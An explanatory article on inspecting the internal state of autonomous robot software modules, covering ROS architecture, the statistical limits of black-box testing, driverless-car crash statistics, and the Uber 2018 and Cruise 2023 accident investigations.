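# Transparency of autonomous robots: inspecting the internal behaviour of individual modules

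## What are a robot's modules, and what does it mean to look inside one?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal without a person steering it. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, inspection drones and the rovers that patrol nuclear sites. Engineers usually build a robot's software from modules, which are separate parts that each have their own task. Each module has a defined interface, which specifies the inputs it accepts and the outputs it passes on. One module finds objects in camera images, another works out where the robot is, and another chooses what to do next.

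A bystander sees only the robot's movements. To learn why the robot moved as it did, an operator, regulator or accident investigator has to find out which module was responsible and what its internal state was at the time. That state may consist of beliefs, scores, half-finished plans or the numbers inside a neural network. A module that people know only by its inputs and outputs is a black box. For robots, transparency means being able to inspect a module's internal state as well.

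### The usual division of labour

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's software into See, Think and Act. Seeing covers perception, which turns raw sensor signals into descriptions of nearby objects and surfaces. Thinking covers localisation, which combines these signals over time to estimate where the robot is, and decision-making, which chooses what to do next. Acting covers motion planning, which turns a decision into a path the robot can physically follow, and control, which issues motor commands and corrects them as the robot drifts.

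The modules run side by side at different speeds, not one after another as the headings suggest. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the trajectory planner 10 times, and the flight controller 200 times, while the 3D map updates only twice. Five plans in a row may therefore rest on the same map. Often the robot doesn't make a decision at a single instant, so an inspector has to know which version of the data each module was using.

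### Nodes and messages

Modules that run at the same time need a way to exchange data, and the most widely used is the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is middleware, software that carries messages between other programs. It began at Stanford in 2007. Engineers increasingly choose its redesigned second version, ROS 2, when timing and reliability matter.

In ROS, a node is a program with its own job, and a module may consist of one node or several. Nodes mostly communicate through topics, which are named channels that each carry one type of message. A node publishes data to a topic, and any node that needs the data subscribes. When a node needs a single answer, such as part of a map, it calls a service on another node. Longer jobs, such as driving to a given point, use an action, which *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes as a request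 with periodic feedback, a response and the option to cancel.

Nodes find one another while the robot is running. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) describes the network they form, the ROS graph, as the robot's software architecture at runtime. Navigation in ROS 2, for instance, has separate nodes for planning, control and recovery, and a navigator node that coordinates them through actions.

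A publisher works the same way however many nodes subscribe, so a developer can read the messages on a topic without changing anything in the robot. Macenski and colleagues count this as an advantage of the design. But the messages contain only what the designers chose to include, and they have good reasons to include little. An interface that exposes more of a component's details ties the rest of the robot to that component and makes it harder to replace. Good modular engineering therefore deliberately hides a module's internals, which makes them harder to inspect.

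### A rover in a waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses a wheeled rover in a nuclear waste store as a worked example. The rover patrols a series of waypoints among steel drums of low-level radioactive waste. At each waypoint it takes a radiation reading, which helps to show whether the drums are still sound. It has to keep a set distance from the drums and avoid high-radiation areas where it can.

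*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 participants, includes a hypothetical case study of a realistic job. In it, a small commercial robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, inspects areas of a nuclear facility that contain radioactive material and takes images for later analysis.

Suppose the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when something blocks the aisle. In the worked example, it abandons B and heads for C. Luckcuck and colleagues don't specify most of the modules around that decision. A typical chain would run as follows, with figures made up for illustration.

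The perception module receives a camera image. A trained network in the module computes successive layers of numbers, called activations, from the pixels and produces a list of candidate objects, each with a score: a drum at 0.95, an obstacle at 0.87, something faint on the floor at 0.31. Only candidates scoring at least 0.5 go to a tracker, which compares them with those from earlier images so that the module treats a pallet seen in thirty successive images as one object. The module then sends out a short, time-stamped message: obstacle, 2 metres ahead, slightly to the left.

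A module that works on a map can't use a position given only relative to the rover, such as "2 metres ahead". The localisation module receives wheel rotations and laser scans, and holds a probability distribution over the rover's possible positions. It sends the most probable position to other nodes so they can convert "2 metres ahead" into a point on the map, which lies between A and B.

That point goes to the decision-making module, which in this design is a BDI agent, a program built from explicit beliefs, desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals it is pursuing). Until now, its intention has been to reach B. The message becomes a new belief that there is an obstacle between A and B. Since the rover must not collide with obstacles, this belief triggers a different plan, and the agent sends on waypoint C as a new goal.

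The motion planner receives the new goal and a map with the obstacle marked on it. It stores a grid of penalties, prohibitively high near the drums, along with several candidate routes and their total penalties. It sends the route with the lowest total to the controller. The controller also receives the rover's current position, stores the difference between that position and the route, and sends speeds to the wheels many times a second. As the rover turns, the camera captures a different stretch of aisle, and new messages pass through the same modules.

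An operator watching through the window can see the robot turn, but not why it turned. There may be a pallet in the aisle, or the network may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, with a score of 0.87. The network may also have detected a drum correctly, but a position estimate that was off by half a metre put the drum in the middle of the aisle. Or the robot may have turned because of a high radiation reading, which doesn't involve the camera.

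### Four kinds of access

Some notation helps to sort out what an inspector could ask for. Gammelli and colleagues define the state of a dynamical system as a minimal set of variables that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes the system's future, however it got to where it is. They have the robot's physical motion in mind and write it in continuous time, but a software module that works in steps fits the same pattern:

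$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is what the module receives at step $t$, $y_t$ is what it sends on, and $x_t$ is what it carries over from one step to the next. (In a looser sense, internal state also includes intermediate results, such as a network's activations, which one could recompute from $x_t$ and $u_t$.) An inspector may get the messages at the interface ($u$ and $y$), a record of the internal state ($x$), the full code or trained weights that make up $f$ and $h$, or the reasons for a decision, meaning an account of which parts of $x_t$ and $u_t$ led to $y_t$.

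The messages show what each module received, what it sent and when. This helps to locate the rover's fault. If perception published an obstacle and the camera image shows an empty aisle, the fault lies in perception, and the agent responded correctly to a bad input. Messages are easy to access in ROS, but an inspector may need permission, because ROS 2 lets designers restrict which nodes may communicate about what. Also, a subscriber that joins late receives earlier messages only if the designers set the topic up that way, as *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* explains.

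A record of internal state shows what information a module held when it acted. It might show that the obstacle cleared the cut-off by a wide margin, or that the localisation module had split its probability between two aisles although its message gave only one position. Someone has to write code to publish this information to a topic or log it. The volume of data is also a problem. *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016) points out that a robot running a reactive plan, one that responds continually to what it senses, may call on elements of the plan thousands of times a minute. The record contains everything the designers chose to log, but doesn't mark which items affected what the module did.

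Reasons tell the operator why the robot chose C and not B. In the worked example, the rover would reply that its sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. To produce that reply, a separate explainer component stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan was triggered and why. This is the most useful kind of access for most people, but it is easy to overrate, because the reply is only as reliable as the stored record and doesn't show whether the sensors were right. If the obstacle had been a shadow, the rover would have given the same reply. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check.

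Someone who has a module's code and weights can test what it would do in situations that have not come up yet, which matters most when deciding whether to let the robot into the store. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) expect that safety certifiers may need source code and, for learning systems, details of the composition and origin of the training data. But code does not record what happened, so to find out why the rover turned on a particular afternoon, an investigator also needs that afternoon's inputs and state to run it on. Having the code also doesn't guarantee understanding it. The weights of a vision network, with the program that runs them, determine its response to every possible image, but nobody can tell from reading them what the network will take for a drum.

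### What "transparent" has meant

Transparency had a narrower meaning when it entered British robot policy. In April 2011 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, issued its Principles of Robotics. Under the fourth principle, robots should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". A robot could meet this requirement by being obviously a machine, even if no one could inspect its internal workings.

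Theodorou and colleagues thought this principle was too weak. They argued that technical documentation on a website might satisfy its wording, leaving users to find, read and understand it. They redefined transparency as an always-on mechanism inside the robot that exposes its decision-making. Users should be able to ask about the robot's capabilities, its goals and progress towards them, its sensory inputs, its reliability and any unexpected events, and get answers they can understand. They also argued that developers could then debug a robot much as programmers debug ordinary software, following it from one action to the next and seeing what triggered each one. They acknowledged that too much information overwhelms users, and that a companion robot that works partly by playing on people's feelings may work less well once people can see how it works.

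Two of the three, Theodorou and Wortham, also co-wrote the paper by Winfield and colleagues, and the draft of IEEE 7001 defines transparency similarly, as a transfer of information to a stakeholder from either the system or its designers. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented at "a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Explainability is the part of transparency that is open to non-experts, the extent to which they can access a system's "internal state and decision-making processes". The standard sets levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups.

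Under this definition, giving the rover's network weights to its operator would not be transparency, since the operator can do nothing with them. The same file might count as transparency for a certifier with the tools to analyse it. A reassuring but false answer doesn't meet the definition either, however easy it is to follow.

The field has not settled on these working definitions. Winfield and colleagues say that the literature has no single definition of transparency. They cite a survey that found the principle in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than any other, but its meaning varies among the guidelines. The European Commission's expert group divides it into traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD treats it as a means of understanding and challenging outcomes. Five years later, Farrell and colleagues still find no universally accepted definitions of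 transparency, explainability or interpretability. They define explainability as something a system can do and transparency as the quality that enables it.

### Rules and trained networks

How much an inspector learns from any of this depends heavily on how the module works. The rover's decision-making module is symbolic, meaning it works with explicit rules, facts and goals that a person can read. RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) is a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, with co-authors from the UK's nuclear regulator. It describes how agent-based software is often a collection of guarded actions, which are actions with conditions attached. For example, the rover might have a rule that if there is an obstacle on the way to the target, it drops the target and chooses another waypoint. When the agent applies that rule, an inspector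 can read both the rule and the belief that triggered it.

The perception module learns its behaviour from training data. Nobody wrote a rule for what a drum looks like, and it is hard to see how anyone could, given dents, rust, bad light and drums half hidden behind other drums. With more (and more varied) pictures, the network can learn to cope with more kinds of drum without an engineer having to foresee each case. That is roughly why learned modules often scale better. But whatever the network has learned is spread across its weights, usually in no form that a person would recognise as a rule. Farrell and colleagues call the choice a compromise between software that is easier to inspect and verify and software that scales.

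For safety-critical work, RAIN compares the choice to picking a programming language, where ease of verification should be a key factor. The rover's designers follow that advice and confine learning to narrow functions such as vision. The workshop's eleven case studies look similar: machine learning is not central in eight, the sector's requirements constrain it in the nuclear one, and the other two use it for perception, on an underwater vehicle's sonar and a fire-fighting drone's cameras. But the participants came largely from formal verification and agent programming, so their examples were likely to lean towards symbolic methods. Gammelli and colleagues describe a recent shift in the other direction, towards end-to-end networks that map sensor data to actions without separately built modules.

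The boundary between readable and unreadable modules is not entirely sharp either. RAIN notes that engineers can sometimes write out what a module has learned as clear rules. Conversely, a symbolic module with thousands of interacting rules could be too complex for most readers to follow. A more serious problem for the rover is that its readable module gets its facts from the unreadable one. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a system that detects a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. Every step after the detection may be logically sound and easy to follow, but the conclusion is still wrong.

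RAIN recommends putting a more analysable "governor" between a learned classifier and the robot's moving parts, to check the classifier's output before the robot acts on it. For example, if the rover's classifier reports a clear aisle, the governor might keep the wheels from turning unless the laser scanner data also shows the aisle is clear.

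## Why is testing a module from the outside not enough?

The rover's builders can learn a good deal without looking at any module's internal state. They can repeatedly block an aisle and watch what the rover does, or feed recorded inputs to a single module and check its outputs. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from an AI safety research institute, summarises the usual case for transparency, which is that such black-box tests provide some confidence and a system people can read allows checks in addition to them.

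There are four reasons to inspect a module's internal behaviour as well as test it from the outside. Tests can't cover very rare failures, and one module can hide another's faults. Engineers have to locate a fault before they can repair it, and holding someone responsible for an accident requires a cause that investigators can trace. Rare failures are the best-known reason, but inspection helps least with them.

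### Rare failures

Suppose the rover meets $n$ blocked aisles and copes with every one. Treat each as an independent trial with the same unknown probability $p$ of a collision. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a rover any worse than that would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

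The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. So 300 clean runs support only the claim that the rover collides in at most 1% of cases. Supporting a claim of at most one in a million takes three million clean runs.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. US traffic in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

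That is the best case, and a single death during testing raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require testers to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Common events require far fewer miles. Against benchmarks of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a few million miles without such an event are enough.

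Around 1990, the usual target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and two papers from 1993 asked whether anyone could show that software was that dependable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who will test for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance of a million more or less has to believe before testing that the program will last that long.

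Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

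Both papers are also pessimistic about judging a system's reliability by examining its parts. Butler and Finelli take the case of three separately written programs that vote on each output, once a second, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Showing that the failures are independent would take as much testing as the original problem. There is also evidence that they often aren't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest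 that this happens because some inputs are hard, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it as well.

They object to mathematical proof for a different reason, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. So a regulator who demands access to a module's internals because testing can't establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate should not expect inspection to establish it either.

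Inspecting the code can help, but only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in around 5,000 years of running. A test team would find such a fault only by luck. Someone reading the code might find it, but would still know little about how many others remain.

### Faults that other modules hide

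RAIN's governor, the checking program between a learned classifier and the wheels, is a sensible precaution, but it also makes the classifier's faults harder to see. In a hypothetical example, the rover's perception module misses 2% of obstacles. The governor compares the module's output with the laser scanner's data and stops the wheels in 95% of those cases. Out of 10,000 obstacles, the module misses 200, the governor stops the rover before 190 of them, and the rover hits the remaining 10, or 0.1% of the total.

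Then the developers release an update that makes the governor faster but less thorough, so it catches only 80% of the misses. The rover now fails in $0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.004$ of cases, or 0.4%. Collisions have quadrupled, even though perception has not changed.

A tester who sees only the rover's behaviour could easily overlook both the original weakness and the change. In a test with 300 obstacles, the old version has a 74% chance of avoiding them all, and the new one still has a 30% chance. If the tester does notice collisions, perception is the obvious explanation, since a pallet was visible in the camera image and the network missed it. The developers could bring the collision rate back to 0.1% by retraining the network, but they would have to cut its misses from 2% to 0.5%, when withdrawing the update would have been enough.

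If the developers had access to the messages between the two modules and a reliable record of where the obstacles were, they would find about six misses by perception in the same 300 encounters. They would then know before the update how much the rover depended on its governor. They could also save the inputs behind each miss and replay them to every new version of the governor. A thousand saved misses would test the governor as thoroughly as 50,000 fresh obstacles, because perception would handle the other 49,000 correctly and leave the governor no errors to correct.

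The messages at the perception module's interface are enough for all of this, so the example supports looking inside the robot, but only indirectly supports looking inside each module. Internal state becomes useful when the developers want to know why perception misses the 2%. A pallet that scored 0.48 against a cut-off of 0.5 needs a different fix from one that the network never proposed as a candidate.

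The multiplication works here because the 95% refers to obstacles that perception has already missed. If engineers measured the governor on ordinary obstacles, got 95% and multiplied, they would be assuming that the two modules fail independently, as with the three voting programs. But the camera and the scanner might both miss a low, dark pallet. In the worst case, the governor would catch none of the obstacles that perception missed, and the rover would fail in the full 2% of cases. Retraining could raise the rover's failure rate without changing either module's score, because the new network might still miss 2% of obstacles, but a different 2% that the scanner also tends to miss. Even a contract, a formal statement of what each module assumes and guarantees, would catch this only if someone had written the dependence into it.

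### Repair and responsibility

The right response depends on why the rover turned away from waypoint B. If there was a real pallet in the aisle, nothing needs repair. An engineer who guesses the wrong reason leaves any fault in place and may add another.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time. Most of the statistical models that predict how software improves with debugging assume that every repair works, or average out the ones that don't. Even successful debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first and the rest are rare and hard to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and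 the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

Testing a module from the outside is sometimes enough to locate a fault, but not to explain it. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and a trial of the planning module from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The module received perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, so perception could not be to blame for any crash. In some 6,000 simulated episodes, it crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. This black-box test located the problem in planning, or possibly in the simulator. To find out what is wrong with the planning, a developer needs to know which other routes the module considered and how it scored them.

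Responsibility depends even more on internal state, because people can judge the same movement very differently depending on its cause. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) compare two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit. The other believes that speeding briefly is the best or only way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same offence for both, but the first case points to a bad map or a misread sign, and the second to a policy that somebody chose and may have to defend in court. According to the paper, German law at the time did not allow speeding even in life-threatening situations.

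Some questions of responsibility can be settled without this much detail. An insurer can set a premium from the number of claims and compensate an injured pedestrian without knowing which module failed. The cause matters when someone has to decide who was at fault, whether to recall the other vehicles, or how to prevent it from happening again, as investigators had to after the Uber and Cruise collisions.

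### Judging a robot by its results

Even a complete understanding of the rover's planner would not reveal how the rover behaves in an aisle with two other robots and a forklift. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that autonomous systems are too complex to verify from a model of the design, as engineers do with trains and aircraft, because their surroundings are unpredictable and the number of other vehicles and people they interact with keeps changing. They conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate such a system as a whole.

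The philosopher Alex John London made a related point in 2019 about medicine, which accepts treatments whose mechanism nobody knows. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They were right to do so, because patients got better. A plausible mechanism would have been weaker evidence, since many treatments with plausible mechanisms have turned out not to work. By the same reasoning, robots with good enough outcome data may not need to meet a stricter standard.

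Such data now exist for one operator. A peer-reviewed Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that the company's robotaxis drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, the robotaxis' rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Their injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and they did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types. The study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require.

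In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an independent comparison. The federal crash data first needed cleaning, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes, because until a rule change in 2025 companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people leave around half of all crashes unreported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, the researchers judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for precision, a rate based on 64 crashes is accurate to within about 25%, so even at the top of that range the cars would have crashed around 60% less often. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap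 of this size, but the result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes counted.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general.

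This is strong evidence about what matters most, and nobody could have got it by reading network weights. It also qualifies Kalra and Paddock's pessimism. They asked what a company could demonstrate before releasing its cars, but Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and they passed 200 million in February 2026. The public was therefore already sharing the road with the cars while the evidence came in.

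That mileage is too low to show that the death rate is below the human one. Even with no deaths in 200 million miles, the upper bound on the rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark of 1.09. The argument from results also covers only companies that publish them. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so their crash rates can't be calculated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which lets it include every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator, but without mileage it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

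### New software, new streets

A crash rate describes particular versions of a robot in particular places. The $3/n$ bound likewise assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. In a December 2025 mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended RAND's conclusion on the assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

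The software in driverless cars changes all the time. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires test evidence from the same version of the software. For learned components, it considers data from earlier versions probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say which results still apply. Medicine differs in this respect, because the aspirin in a pharmacy is the same compound that patients took in the trials. Sifakis and Harel point out with some concern that a company can alter a car's critical software overnight with an over-the-air update.

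On the strict view, the count of miles driven restarts from zero with each new release. If a new release has driven two million miles without an injury, the upper bound on its injury rate is 150 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 77, however good the previous release was.

Results also vary by city. IIHS's overall reduction of 68% combines reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco with a crash rate in Austin that was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The Austin sample was small, and the differences may partly reflect how people drive in each city. Still, nobody could have predicted the San Francisco figure from the Phoenix one, and neither would help much in predicting results in a city with snow.

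However, starting from zero after every change is too strict, because a release that only corrects spelling on the passenger's screen doesn't make 200 million miles of driving irrelevant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a method for calculating how much of the old evidence still counts. The assessor states what is known about how the failure rates before and after the change are related, then uses a cautious form of Bayesian inference to combine this with the miles driven. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change, so the car needs fewer new miles than if testing started from zero.

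The results depend on what the assessor can justify believing about the change, and much of the evidence for that has to come from inside the robot. If the rover's developers can show that an update touched only the governor, they can keep the 2% miss rate they measured for perception and run all their new tests on the governor. If one trained network did both jobs, they couldn't justify doing this. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests using simple safety subsystems in a similar way, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can build these without machine learning, verify them by conventional means, and combine that evidence with the miles driven.

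Inspection can let each test mile justify more confidence in the robot. That is a better argument for inspection than the hope of proving that a robot almost never fails. The gain may be small, though. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that comes from a successful development process and has also run for a long time without failing. Together, the two kinds of evidence justified more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

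## What have accident investigators learned from records of internal state?

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged another in San Francisco in October 2023. In both cases, investigators obtained video and time-stamped records of what the car's modules had computed. Readers can therefore distinguish the findings that depended on the internal records from those that a roadside camera could have supplied.

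### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 pm, a woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the car's sensor data and built a timeline from it. The table below condenses the one in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

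| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Speed (mph) and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 44.3 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 44.6 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 44.8 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 44.8 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 44.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 44.6 |
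| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 43.8, plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 43.2, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 40.5, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian and never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its likely goal, which depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

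Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. To estimate how fast something is moving, a tracker needs its position $p$ at two different times:

$$v \approx \frac{p_t - p_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta}$$

After a label changed, the software kept only $p_t$, so it usually treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted, the software used the goal associated with that label to predict that she would move along the adjacent lane instead of across the road. Labelling her consistently as a pedestrian could have helped, because the software could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk.

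At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber was worried about false alarms and relied on the operator to step in, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

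The one-second delay mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the car had detected the woman but was still not planning to avoid her. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was only about 22 metres from her when the delay began, and at 5 m/s³ the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to their limit. By a rough calculation, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties.

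An outside camera would have shown the woman crossing and the car failing to brake hard, but it might also have misled investigators. The radar detected her more than three seconds before she became visible in the car's own forward video, which happened only about two seconds before impact. From that video alone, it looks as if nothing could have detected her much earlier. The car also slowed slightly in the last two seconds, following a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact to slow for a right turn at the next junction. Someone measuring the car's speed from video could mistake this for a late reaction to her.

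Investigators could only have learned about the changing labels, the discarded positions and the braking delay from Uber's records and its account of how the software worked. But the NTSB didn't need this information to conclude that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down 23 times in about the last three minutes, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Volvo didn't need Uber's internal records for its simulations either. They suggested that the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off, would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, assuming perfect sensors.

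The internal records were most useful for repairing the software. Uber changed it to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking even when it would only soften a collision. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. It told the NTSB that this version would have recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

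### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise car was a robotaxi with no operator on board. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. In January 2024, Cruise published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's handling of the collision (Cruise, 2024). Its technical annex is by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the car's recorded data frame by frame.

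The robotaxi tracked the pedestrian and labelled her correctly until the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, not what might happen if the Nissan hit her. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

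The car's mistakes after the impact are harder to excuse. A collision detector registered the contact and used the tracker's latest data to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the laser scanners had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracker therefore placed her beside the car, and the detector reported a side impact. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it pulled the car over to the outermost lane.

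The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software didn't accept its position as a proper place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only after its left rear wheel had fallen out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, though a witness might have thought the car had detected her.

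Street video could have shown the order of events, including the dragging, but not that the car had wrongly detected a side impact or that the map contained a mistake. It would also have given investigators an obvious reason to suspect the object classifier, because the car stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person shortly before hitting her. The annex Cruise published rules out this error as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so a better classifier would have led to the same response.

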